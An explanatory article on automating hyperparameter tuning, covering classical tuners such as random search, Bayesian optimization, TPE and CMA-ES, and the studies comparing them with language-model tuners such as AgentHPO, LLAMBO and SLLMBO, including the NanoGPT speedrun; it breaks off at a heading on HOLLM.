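# Language-model agents tuning hyperparameters and rewriting training scripts

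## What is being tuned, and how was tuning automated before language models?

Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good settings for a machine-learning training run. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Hyperparameters are the settings someone has to choose before training starts, such as how many layers the model has, how large each adjustment is, and how much text the model reads between adjustments. Researchers automated the search long before language models could help, using algorithms that propose a configuration, wait for the result and propose another. Since 2023 they have also used language models, at first to suggest values and later as agents, meaning language models that run in a loop with tools, which edit the training program, launch it and read the results.

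Whatever proposes the next configuration, algorithm or language model, is the tuner. Each training run it asks for is a trial.

### What the settings do

A training script is a program, often a single file. It defines the target model (the one being trained, not any language model doing the tuning), an optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors), and a loop. On each pass, or step, the loop feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), and uses the optimizer to adjust the parameters slightly. The script also measures the same error on text the model never trains on, which is called the validation loss and should be as low as possible.

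In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) took a real training script for a language model of about 50 million parameters. They had a program collect every top-level variable with a capitalized name and a fixed value, which produced 14 hyperparameters. Depth, the number of layers, starts at 8, and they let it range from 4 to 24. The batch size starts at 524,288 tokens. Four separate learning rates apply to different parts of the model. One setting is a pattern of letters that determines which layers attend only to nearby text and which attend to all of it.

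The learning rate scales every adjustment, and a toy problem shows how much it matters. Suppose a model has a single parameter w, which starts at 1, and its loss is w², so the best value of w is 0. Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts the learning rate times the slope (2w) from w at each step, which multiplies w by 1 − 2 × the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Multiplier per step | w after ten steps | Loss |
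|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (too low) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 (about right) | 0.2 | 0.0000001 | almost 0 |
| 1.1 (too high) | −1.2 | 6.2 | 38 |

When a simple model is trained with too low a learning rate, the run ends before the model has made much progress. If the rate is too high, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the model finishes far worse than it began. Real networks fail in the same two ways, but nobody can calculate a good rate for them beforehand.

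Careful tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2015 experiment on judging whether product reviews were positive. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, reached 91.56% accuracy after careful tuning. Two convolutional neural networks, then the state of the art, scored 91.58% and 92.22%.

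### Why the search is expensive

A tuner tries to minimize a function f(λ), where λ is a list of hyperparameter values and f(λ) is the resulting validation loss. Each evaluation of f requires training a model. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of a standard image network that takes more than two hours to train on a small dataset using a modest cloud machine. The gradient of f is usually unavailable, and f may have several local minima or large flat regions. Some configurations need more memory than the GPU has, so the run crashes and returns no loss.

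The results are also noisy. The same script with different random numbers gives a slightly different loss, so a small gain may be luck.

The settings also interact. The best learning rate changes as other settings change, which makes it hard to tune them one at a time. The AI company Prime Intellect saw this when it had 18 language models try to improve a training script, an experiment it describes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. After Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could no longer improve the script with any single change, it tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Claude Opus 5 retuned an optimizer setting after the rest of the recipe had changed and found a further improvement.

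### Grids and random draws

The obvious method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. The number of trials is the product of the number of values for each, so it grows quickly. Trying two values for each of the 14 settings above would take 16,384 trials. At five minutes a trial, the length Ferreira and colleagues used, those would take 57 days on one GPU. Three values each would take about 45 years.

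Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, showed that drawing configurations at random works better than grid search, because usually only a few hyperparameters matter much and nobody knows in advance which. If nine trials cover two settings and only one affects the result, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of that setting, while random search tests nine. In their experiments, random search equalled or beat pure grid search in a small fraction of the computing time. They also compared it with experts who combined grids with their own judgment to tune a model with 32 hyperparameters. Random search did equally well on four of seven datasets and better on one.

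The number of trials random search needs depends on how many settings matter. Suppose three settings matter and the good values of each fill half its range. A random draw then has a 1 in 8 chance of being good, and Franceschi and colleagues calculate that 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, regardless of how many other hyperparameters the script has. If ten settings matter, the same calculation gives about 3,000 draws. Random search also leaves gaps. Four draws over two settings have only a 3 in 32 chance of covering all four quarters of the space. The most obvious defect is that random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

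### One step of Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. It dates from the 1970s, and DeepMind used it to tune AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After each trial, the tuner fits a predictive model, called the surrogate, to all the results so far. The surrogate takes little compute to run. For any untried configuration, it gives a mean, which estimates the loss, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The classic surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations give similar losses. Its uncertainty is therefore small near configurations the tuner has tried and grows with distance from them. An acquisition function combines the mean and standard deviation into one score, and the tuner tries the configuration with the best score next.

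This example of one step uses invented numbers. A tuner has tried three learning rates: 0.01 gave a loss of 3.40, 0.04 gave 3.30 and 0.16 gave 3.50. The best loss so far, β, is 3.30. There are two candidates for the fourth trial. At 0.035, close to the best rate so far, the surrogate predicts a mean loss of 3.295 with a standard deviation of 0.01. At 0.02, between two earlier trials, it predicts a mean loss of 3.33, which is worse than β, but with a standard deviation of 0.06.

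The most common acquisition function is expected improvement: the average amount by which a candidate would beat β, counting every failure to beat it as zero. For a bell-shaped prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it comes to

EI = σ × [ν × Φ(ν) + φ(ν)], where ν = (β − μ) / σ.

Φ(ν) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below ν, and φ(ν) is the height of the standard bell curve at ν.

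| Candidate | μ | σ | ν | Chance of beating 3.30 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 3.295 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.01 × (0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352) = 0.0070 |
| 0.02 | 3.33 | 0.06 | −0.5 | 31% | 0.06 × (−0.5 × 0.309 + 0.352) = 0.0119 |

So the tuner picks 0.02, although that trial will probably disappoint. If it does succeed it may succeed by a lot, whereas 0.035 can hardly improve on 3.30 by more than one or two hundredths. A tuner that scored candidates only by their chance of improvement would choose 0.035, and would go on creeping around the best point it already had. Suppose the trial at 0.02 comes back at 3.27. That becomes the new β, the tuner refits the surrogate to four points, the uncertainty around 0.02 shrinks, and the step repeats. (A real tuner scores many candidates at each step, over all the hyperparameters at once.)

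The computation a Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of trials and becomes impractical after a few thousand. Gaussian processes also work poorly with settings that are not numbers, or that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the width of a ninth layer in a model that may have only eight layers.

### TPE and CMA-ES

The tree-structured Parzen estimator, or TPE, is a form of Bayesian optimization that models where good configurations lie rather than predicting the loss of a given configuration. It sorts past trials into a good group, say the best 15%, and a bad group, and estimates how densely each group fills each part of the search space. Then it samples candidates from the good group's density and keeps the one with the highest ratio of good density to bad. Franceschi and colleagues note that this ratio rises and falls with expected improvement,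 so TPE approximates the calculation above without a Gaussian process. Its state between trials is the list of past configurations and losses, plus the two density estimates it rebuilds from that list. With a 15% cutoff, the good group would hold only three configurations after 20 trials, so early density estimates and proposals are rough.

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, searches without building a model of the loss. It draws a batch of configurations from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, ranks them by result, moves the centre of the distribution towards the better ones, and stretches it along the directions in which they lay. If good trials tended to combine a higher learning rate with a larger batch, the next distribution tilts that way, so the method captures interactions between settings. Between trials it keeps the centre, which is itself a configuration,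 a single number for the overall spread, called the step size, and a covariance matrix that records the distribution's shape. For 13 numerical settings, that matrix holds 91 distinct numbers. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a person or a language model can read this state fairly easily, whereas TPE's densities are hard to put into words. A language model used as the tuner has no such state of its own and keeps only the text put in its prompt from one call to the next.

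### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the evidence on agents comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest run by the researcher Keller Jordan, in which people compete to train a small language model as efficiently as they can. The starting point is a copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, and the training text comes from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Entrants must reach a validation loss of 3.28, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly 1 in 27, as a geometric average. The target is the loss of a GPT-2 replication by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

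The wall-clock track measures training time on eight H100s. Under the rules Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) set out in the *Modded-NanoGPT* repository, entrants may not alter the stream of training or validation text or switch on extra compiler options. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is 3.28 or lower, unless they changed only the engineering and not the learning. Everything else is allowed. One early record came solely from upgrading PyTorch, the underlying software library. By March 2026, a series of 77 records had cut the time to 1.43 minutes.

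The optimizer track counts training steps instead. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the model's architecture and the data stay fixed, and entrants may change only the optimizer, the initial parameter values, the schedules (how settings such as the learning rate vary during the run) and related hyperparameters. Running time doesn't count, so an optimizer that needs twice the computation per step is not penalized. This track is much closer to hyperparameter tuning in the older sense than the wall-clock track is, where skill in programming GPUs also helps.

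METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, lists the requirements for a good test of optimizing ability, and the speedrun meets most of them. The score is unambiguous, and a run takes under two minutes, so checking a result is fairly quick even with repeats. Progress has come in regular small steps rather than rare breakthroughs, and there is some record of how much human work each step took. An experimenter can therefore start an agent from any step and compare its work with what people did next.

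The chain is useful because it is public, but that also weakens it somewhat. An agent that starts from an old record may have seen the later ones in its training data, while one that starts from the newest record builds on whatever other agents have contributed and has no easy gains left to find. METR, in an earlier analysis of the records, also notes that the chain preserves only ideas that worked, and that a model this small may be a poor guide to training large ones. The second concern is fair but not decisive, because Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

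### Three jobs for a language model

Experiments in this field give language models rather different work, and results from one kind do not carry over to another.

The narrowest task for a language model is to propose values for a fixed list of hyperparameters, after a person has chosen the list and the range for each one. TPE or CMA-ES can do the same task with the same budget, so this is the fairest setting for comparing them directly with a language model. However, the model cannot try any change that isn't on the list.

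In free editing, the agent isn't limited to a list of settings. It receives the training script and may rewrite it, so it can replace the optimizer or add a component as easily as change a learning rate. This gives it more ways to improve the result, but also more ways to break the script. Karpathy's autoresearch, a small public program that has an agent improve a training script, works this way, as do agents on the speedrun, within the rules of each track. The classical tuners above can be used here only if a person first turns the possible edits into a list of settings.

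The remaining job is to reproduce an improvement that people have already made. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 such tasks, built from successive speedrun records. The agent gets the script of one record and has to match the speedup of the next. In most versions it also gets a description of the next record, as pseudocode, plain text or a short paper. The agent then doesn't need to come up with the idea, so a failure suggests that it had trouble turning the idea into working, faster code. Without a description, the task is free editing, starting from the same script as the human record-holder.

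## How does a language model propose hyperparameters?

The simplest way to use a language model as a tuner is to describe the problem in ordinary text and ask for a configuration. This needs no surrogate or acquisition function, and usually no extra training. Researchers have tested this approach since 2023. Whether it beats a classical tuner depends heavily on how many trials each gets.

### The prompt loop

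A program gives the language model a prompt containing the task, the hyperparameters with their permitted ranges, and the score to improve. The language model returns a configuration, normally in a fixed format that the program can read. The program trains the target model with that configuration, measures the validation loss, adds the configuration and its loss to the prompt, and runs the language model again to get another configuration. It repeats this until it reaches the trial limit.

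In this invented example, the target model is a small image classifier. The prompt allows learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, batch sizes from 32 to 512, and two optimizers, Adam and SGD.

| Round | Past trials in the prompt | Configuration the language model returns | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | learning rate 0.001, batch 128, Adam | 0.92 |
| 2 | round 1 | learning rate 0.003, batch 128, Adam | 1.10 |
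| 3 | rounds 1 and 2 | learning rate 0.0005, batch 128, Adam | 0.85 |

After the bad result in round 2, the model moves the learning rate the other way, as a person would, though no rule requires it to. Bayesian optimization scores many candidates with a formula and picks the best. The language model instead generates the next configuration as text that follows the history, so the configuration may repeat an earlier one, fall outside the permitted range, or be impossible to parse.

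The model's advantage is its prior knowledge of machine learning. For example, a learning rate of 0.001 with Adam is a common textbook choice, so the model's first proposal is already a fair guess, whereas a random draw could fall anywhere in the same ranges.

### Ten trials on a standard benchmark

In *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) ran this loop on HPOBench, a public collection of tuning problems. They paired eight datasets with four kinds of target model (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks), giving 32 tasks with two to five hyperparameters each. Every tuner got ten trials. The language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced.

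GPT-4 Turbo beat random search on 81% of the tasks, GPT-4 on 69%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 44%, which is less than half. Bayesian optimization beat random search on 50% of the tasks with a Gaussian process as its surrogate and on 56% with a random forest. Zhang and colleagues don't report head-to-head wins against Bayesian optimization, but they ranked all six methods on every task. GPT-4 Turbo's average rank was 2.42, against 3.45 for the better Bayesian version.

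These results warrant caution because each comes from a single run and because the prompts included the benchmark's default value for every hyperparameter. The model could therefore have made a respectable first proposal by copying the defaults.

Zhang and colleagues also tried longer runs. This table gives the share of tasks on which each tuner beat random search with the same number of trials. The last two rows exclude the neural networks, which took too long to train that many times.

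| Trials | GPT-4 Turbo | Bayesian, Gaussian process | Bayesian, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 50% | 56% |
| 30 | 91% | 84% | 72% |
| 60 | 88% | 92% | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 92% | 92% |

GPT-4 Turbo kept the best average rank up to 60 trials. By 100, the Gaussian-process version had passed it.

In a separate test on image classifiers, the model beat random search over 30 trials even when told only that it was helping to tune a neural network. Naming the dataset and the architecture improved the first two proposals, but by the tenth trial the loss was about the same with every version of the prompt, including one that named the wrong architecture.

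Results on toy functions were weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten evaluations to minimize each of several standard two-variable test functions. They then shifted the functions by a small random amount so that a memorized answer would no longer work. On the Ackley function, whose minimum is at (0, 0), the model found the exact minimum in every run. After the shift, its average loss ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 across four prompt and sampling settings, still better than random search at 5.3. The model did worse than random search in three of the four settings on the shifted Himmelblau function, and in all four on a stretched quadratic bowl. It also tried some points more than once. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying the function was deterministic gave equal or better results on eight of ten functions.

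In another variant, GPT-4 Turbo had to write a function that builds a model and an optimizer for predicting New York taxi data, and to choose which hyperparameters that function should accept. If the code was invalid, the program sent back the error. In later rounds, GPT-4 Turbo tuned its own function by calling it with new values. After five trials the average test loss was 0.00028, far below the 0.0038 from random search, but more than twice the 0.00012 that GPT-4 Turbo reached when people chose the list of hyperparameters. Having GPT-4 Turbo write the function did remove the need for a person to define the search space.

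### AgentHPO and its "human" benchmark

In Zhang and colleagues' loop, an ordinary program does everything except choose the values. In *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Liu, Gao and Li (2024) give the rest of the work to language-model agents too. Their system, AgentHPO, which they describe as the first of its kind, has two agents. The Creator reads a plain-language description of the dataset, the target model, the goal and the permitted ranges, and proposes a configuration with its reasons. The Executor writes those values into the configuration file, runs the training script, reads the training log and records a summary. Before its next proposal, the Creator reads the accumulated records, which describe how each run went as well as its final score.

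Liu and colleagues tested AgentHPO on 12 tasks, including image classification, translation, film recommendation and house-price prediction, with ten trials per run. With GPT-4, its best result was on average 6.66% better than random search and 1.52% better than what the paper reports as the best human performance.

The "human" score is the best of 100 random-search trials, with no humans involved. Liu and colleagues use it as a stand-in because 100 random draws have about a 99% chance of hitting the best 5% of the search space. It's a reasonable baseline for a ten-trial tuner, and GPT-4 beat it on nine of the 12 tasks, but it doesn't show how the agent compares with an expert. More than half of the 1.52% also comes from one task, classifying photographs of butterflies, where AgentHPO scored 85.9% and random search scored 78.3%. Liu and colleagues didn't compare AgentHPO with Bayesian optimization.

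### Comparisons with Optuna

Later studies mostly compare language models against a stronger baseline, the TPE sampler in Optuna, an open-source tuning library. They also use better language models, which are more likely to give usable answers. Kochnev, Goodarzi and colleagues (2025), in *Optuna vs Code Llama*, found that only about a third of the replies from Code Llama, an open model for programming, were relevant, and that the batch size it suggested most often was zero. Naphade, Bansal and Pareek (2025), in *Small LLMs with Expert Blocks Are Good Enough for Hyperparamter Tuning*, had similar trouble with models of up to 3.8 billion parameters. The problem had nearly gone by June 2026, when Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, checked every proposal from seven commercial and open models against the permitted ranges and rejected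 almost none.

Kochnev and colleagues dealt with the bad replies by training Code Llama further on thousands of past tuning results, most of them from Optuna. The retrained model could then suggest a learning rate, batch size and momentum for an image network without any trials on that network. Its best suggestions did about as well as Optuna's best, with an error measure of 0.404 against 0.416 and widely overlapping uncertainty. This method saves training runs only for someone who tunes many similar networks, since the first round of training data alone took 3,700 runs.

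Unmodified models have since done well at choosing hyperparameters for fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns a new task. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to choose eight hyperparameters for fine-tuning a small language model to classify film reviews. Over three runs, Claude's choices averaged 92.4% test accuracy after about nine trials, while Optuna's TPE reached 92.2% after 20. With so few runs the accuracies are indistinguishable, so the advantage is that Claude needed fewer trials. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, when the agent inferred from the training log that the model was learning too slowly and, among other changes, raised the learning rate fivefold.

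*Prior or Feedback?* (Chan and Mora Jimenez, 2026) found a clearer gap between a language model and TPE. The task was to adapt neural operators, networks that predict how a physical system such as a flowing fluid evolves, to new conditions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and TPE had 20 trials each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended with the lower test error in 35 of 36 runs.

Practitioners have also begun to rely on the method. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tuned part of the language-model training in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* with LLMTuna, a prompted tuner they wrote, because it needed fewer trials than Optuna.

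The widest comparison, *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), is harder to interpret. It collected 30 machine-learning repositories and gave each tuner five trials after a baseline run. A score of 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the repository's published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.31, while the best classical tuner scored 0.02 and TPE scored −0.11. However, the score counts only the fifth trial, not the best of the five. Anyone using random search would keep the best configuration, so this rule penalizes tuners that explore and probably exaggerates the gap. The language models also saw task descriptions and training logs, which the classical tuners cannot use. Even so, Sonnet's last configuration failed to beat the baseline on seven of the 30 tasks.

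Rodrigues and colleagues raise the most serious objection to this line of work. Their tuner, like earlier ones, tests a fixed default configuration before it calls the language model. On eight small tabular datasets, that default averaged 88.7% accuracy in cross-validation (repeated tests on held-back parts of the training data), while a single random draw averaged 83.7%. Eleven proposals from Claude Haiku, a small model, raised the default's cross-validation accuracy by 0.4 percentage points but did not improve accuracy on fresh test data. When random search started from the same default, Haiku led by 0.2 points after two trials, had lost the lead by five, and was 0.4 points behind by 12.

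This is a good reason to distrust any early lead a language model has over a classical tuner that starts with no prior knowledge, but it doesn't apply to every result above.

Chan and Mora Jimenez did not give any tuner a default configuration to start from. In Li's experiment, the starting configuration was poor, and the first proposal improved on it by about four percentage points. Stronger models also did better on Rodrigues and colleagues' own datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max both averaged 89.9% after 12 proposals, while TPE without the default reached 89.5% after 12 trials and 90.1% after 40. Whether good first proposals come from reasoning or recall is a separate question.

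### Why a small budget favours prior knowledge

A language model can propose sensible hyperparameters on the first trial, whereas a classical tuner starts with only the ranges to search. Optuna's TPE draws its first ten configurations at random unless the user changes that setting, so in a ten-trial comparison it is just random search.

Chan and Mora Jimenez measured this head start and found that their language model's median first proposal beat 91.7% of random configurations. The chance that at least one of n random configurations beats that proposal is 1 − 0.917ⁿ.

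| Random draws | Chance that at least one beats the first proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 40 | 97% |

The first proposal is therefore worth about eight random trials, which is most of a ten-trial budget but less than a tenth of a 100-trial one. In AgentHPO, GPT-4's average lead over random search likewise fell from 61% after one trial to under 7% after ten.

Classical tuners also improve as results accumulate, because their surrogate or density estimates are based on more data. Language models use results too. When Huai and colleagues hid the outcomes of earlier trials from Qwen3-32B, an open model, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05. But prior knowledge can keep a model close to conventional settings. When Li tuned 12 hyperparameters of XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, every run with a language model settled on trees five to seven levels deep. CMA-ES,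 which had 50 trials to the language model's about 13, found an unusual combination with eight levels and scored very slightly higher on average. On one of Rodrigues and colleagues' datasets, Haiku stayed near the default even with 40 trials and reached 73% test accuracy, while random search reached 82%. Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7-max did move away from the default and matched random search.

The number of trials a classical tuner needs to catch up with a language model varies widely. Random search with a good default caught up with Haiku within five trials, while a Gaussian process took between 60 and 100 to catch up with GPT-4 Turbo. In Chan and Mora Jimenez's experiment, TPE hadn't caught up by trial 20, although it was still improving in several runs, and it remained behind on two of the tasks when given 25 trials. Ferreira and colleagues compared the two kinds of tuner on autoresearch, and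 other researchers have tried to combine their advantages. LLAMBO, for example, puts a language model inside Bayesian optimization.

The cost of each trial limits how many can be run. Ten rounds with GPT-4 cost Zhang and colleagues as little as five cents, and a full AgentHPO run cost about three dollars. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of trials that each take hours on a GPU, and there may be money for only ten or 20 such trials. If a trial takes a second, a classical tuner can run hundreds, so the difference in starting points matters little.

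## How is a language model placed inside a Bayesian optimization loop?

Bayesian optimization picks some starting trials, fits a surrogate to the results, generates candidates, scores them, and runs the best one. A language model can do any of these steps while ordinary code does the rest. Researchers build such hybrids to combine the language model's good early guesses with the record-keeping that lets classical tuners catch up later.

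### Where the language model can stand

The easiest way to use a language model in a Bayesian optimization loop is to have it choose the starting trials, which a classical tuner usually draws at random. The model is not needed after that.

A language model can also act as the surrogate, predicting the result of an untried configuration from a list of past trials. Or it can generate candidates for a surrogate and an acquisition function to choose from. In some designs, ordinary code first picks a region of the search space, and the language model proposes configurations only inside it. In the loosest arrangement, a language model and a classical tuner take turns, and each receives the other's results. Centaur, a 2026 design by Ferreira and colleagues, also gives the language model the internal state of its classical tuner, CMA-ES.

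A few projects use the language model to configure or design parts of the optimizer instead of choosing trials. LLaMA-ES (2024) uses one to set the hyperparameters of CMA-ES, and FunBO (2025) uses one to invent acquisition functions.

### LLAMBO

LLAMBO uses the language model for three of these jobs: choosing starting trials, proposing candidates and making predictions. Liu, Astorga and colleagues (2024), a different group from AgentHPO's, describe it in *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization*. They used GPT-3.5 without further training. Each prompt describes the target model and the dataset, lists past trials if there are any, and gives instructions for the job. Trials appear as plain text, with each hyperparameter's name and value followed by the score.

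The language model suggests the starting trials in response to a single prompt for several varied configurations that are likely to work well. Liu and colleagues tried three versions of this prompt. The first named only the target model and its hyperparameters, the second added basic facts such as the number of rows and columns in the dataset, and the third also included statistics such as how strongly the columns correlate. A Gaussian process or TPE then continued the search from the five suggested points. Even the first prompt led to better searches than random starting points did, and the extra information helped further, mostly in the first five trials. The suggested points were less varied than random ones because the language model tended to change several hyperparameters together.

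To generate later candidates, LLAMBO states a score and asks for a configuration that would achieve it. When lower scores are better, the target is

s′ = s_min − α × (s_max − s_min),

where s_min and s_max are the best and worst results so far. A positive α asks for something better than any trial has achieved. A negative α asks for a result inside the range already seen. Liu and colleagues found that the average candidate got better as α rose towards zero and worse beyond it, although the best single candidates came at α = 0.01. Higher values also made the candidates more alike. They settled on −0.1.

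In the invented learning-rate search from earlier, the losses after four trials were 3.40, 3.30, 3.50 and 3.27, so the target is 3.27 + 0.1 × 0.23 = 3.293. The prompt lists each loss followed by the learning rate that produced it, and ends with the target loss of 3.293 and no learning rate. The language model fills in the missing learning rate. LLAMBO repeats this 20 times to get 20 candidates.

LLAMBO then needs a prediction and an uncertainty estimate for each candidate. The prompt for this reverses the order, giving each configuration before its result, and ends with the candidate. LLAMBO collects ten answers and uses their mean and standard deviation as the surrogate's output. Suppose two of the candidates are 0.025 and 0.03. The predictions for 0.025 cluster around 3.275, while those for 0.03 are spread evenly from 3.24 to 3.33. The expected improvement of each over the best loss, 3.27,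 is as follows.

| Candidate | Mean of ten predictions | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3.275 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| 0.03 | 3.285 | 0.03 | 0.0059 |
| 0.03, if its predictions were three times closer together | 3.285 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

LLAMBO would run 0.03 next, but this choice depends on the spread of the ten answers. The last row shows that if the language model's predictions were overconfident, with the same average but too little spread, LLAMBO would instead choose 0.025, close to the point already tested.

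The first version sent the same prompt each time, and its predictions were overconfident. Language models are sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt, so Liu and colleagues began shuffling the past trials before each prediction. This made the predictions more accurate and the uncertainty estimates more realistic. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no principled basis in probability. A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from stated assumptions about how results vary across the search space, whereas the spread of ten answers measures only how much the language model's output varies.

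LLAMBO also has an alternative surrogate that is closer to TPE. The language model sees past trials labelled 1 if they were among the best 25% and 0 otherwise, and estimates the chance that a new configuration deserves a 1. This is enough to rank candidates by expected improvement. In TPE, expected improvement is proportional to

1 / [γ + (1 − γ) × g/l],

where γ is the share of trials counted as good, and l and g are the densities of good and bad trials at the candidate. By Bayes' rule, g/l equals the odds that the candidate is bad, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). Substituting this reduces the whole expression to P(good)/γ. The language model therefore has to estimate only one probability, not two densities. In a single run on each of 25 tasks, this version did slightly worse than the one that predicts scores, so Liu and colleagues used the latter in their main tests.

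### How well LLAMBO tuned

The main tests used Bayesmark, a public benchmark, with five datasets and five kinds of target model. Every tuner started from the same five random points, so LLAMBO did not use its own starting suggestions. Over 25 trials, repeated five times per task, LLAMBO had the lowest average regret, the gap between the best result found and the best known result. Its lead was largest early on. It also came first on 24 tasks from HPOBench.

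The results varied by target model. This table gives average ranks among ten tuners on the public datasets, where 1 is best.

| Target model | LLAMBO | Best classical tuner |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 2.02 | 3.66 |
| AdaBoost | 3.62 | 4.74 |
| Random forest | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| Support vector machine | 4.82 | 4.64 |
| Neural network | 5.06 | 4.40 |

The column on the right takes the best of nine competing methods separately for each row, so it somewhat overstates how well any single one performs. Even so, LLAMBO's weakest results were on neural networks, the target models that matter most for tuning training scripts, and four classical tuners ranked above it there. It did better on private and synthetic datasets, where it ranked first on neural networks by a small margin (4.10 against 4.25). Results for those datasets cannot have been in GPT-3.5's training data, so LLAMBO's lead there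 does not come from memorized results. It may still come from general knowledge of which settings usually work.

The prompt for generating candidates includes instructions to avoid round numbers and the edges of the permitted ranges. Without such guidance, 69% of the proposals were both valid and new, compared with 92% for the full prompt.

All these searches were short, and the results give no indication of whether LLAMBO would stay ahead after 100 trials.

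### The 2025 reproduction

Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025) tested LLAMBO again in *Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*. They replaced GPT-3.5 with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model they ran themselves, and rebuilt the classical baselines from standard libraries.

The starting suggestions gave lower regret than random or evenly spaced starting points and varied less from run to run. The fullest description of the dataset worked best. The candidate generator's proposals were better on average than those from TPE or random sampling, although every method eventually produced some strong candidates.

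LLAMBO's surrogate did not do as well in the reproduction. Liu and colleagues reported that it predicted results more accurately than both a Gaussian process and SMAC, a Bayesian tuner that uses a random forest as its surrogate. In the reproduction, SMAC was the most accurate, and LLAMBO was worse than both when few trials were available. In both studies, the Gaussian process had the most reliable uncertainty estimates. For a bell-shaped prediction, about 68% of true results should fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The Gaussian process came close to that share, while too many results fell outside LLAMBO's ranges.

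Rychert and colleagues conclude that their results broadly confirm the original claims. That is fair for the starting suggestions and the candidates, but generous for the surrogate. The surrogate results may differ because the original prompts were developed with GPT-3.5 and the reproduction used another language model, or because the baselines were rebuilt. Either way, the surrogate's accuracy seems to be the least dependable of LLAMBO's advantages. They report results for each component but not for complete searches, so the reproduction does not show whether LLAMBO as a whole still beats classical tuners.

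Both groups tested what the text contributes by removing the task description and replacing the hyperparameters' names with neutral labels. Predictions became less accurate in both studies. In the reproduction, accuracy fell most when there were few past trials, and the surrogate also became more overconfident. The language model was therefore using the meaning of names such as "learning rate" as well as patterns in the numbers.

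The smaller models, Gemma 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, often left out hyperparameters or returned text that the program could not read, and their predictions were unrelated to the actual results. LLAMBO needs a language model that can follow a strict format hundreds of times and give usable numerical estimates. Among the open models tested, only the 70-billion-parameter one could do both.

The version of LLAMBO in OptunaHub, a collection of add-ons for Optuna, differs somewhat from the one described in the LLAMBO paper. Ferreira and colleagues found that it labels past trials only as good or bad, chooses non-numerical settings at random, and hides failed trials from the surrogate. They also wrote a version that follows the paper, and both versions finished well behind TPE and CMA-ES on autoresearch.

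### SLLMBO takes turns

SLLMBO leaves the classical tuner, TPE, intact. Before each trial, a program randomly picks either the language model or TPE, with equal probability, to propose the next configuration. Both use the full trial history, so a good proposal from one can guide the other.

Mahammadli and Ertekin arrived at this design in *Sequential Large Language Model-Based Hyper-parameter Optimization* (2024) after trying language models alone. The models tended to propose configurations close to ones that had already worked. On a dataset of household energy use, the scores from GPT-3.5 Turbo's trials had a standard deviation of about 2.0, compared with 6.4 for Optuna. The program stopped a run after 15 trials without improvement, so many runs ended after about 20 of the planned 50 trials. Such a narrow search works well if the first guess is near the best configuration, but otherwise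 it settles on a mediocre one.

Adding TPE widened the search. Mahammadli and Ertekin tested the mixture on 14 tasks, using two kinds of decision-tree model on each of seven tabular datasets. It beat the language model alone on 12 tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on nine with GPT-4o. They also report that it beat classical tuning on nine tasks. The evidence is limited because every configuration ran once with the same random seed and many of the margins were under 1%.

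GPT-4o's first configuration was better than a random one on most tasks, but after 50 trials, searches that had started from the random configuration had lower test error on six of the eight regression tasks. GPT-4o and TPE took turns in both sets of searches, which differed only in their starting configuration. With single runs this could be chance, but it fits the pattern in which a good start saves several trials and then its advantage fades. Taking turns also seems to need a reasonably long search to help. When Mahammadli and Ertekin stopped searches after just five trials without improvement, the Gemini mixture beat Optuna on only six of 14 tasks.

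### HOLLM confines the model to a region

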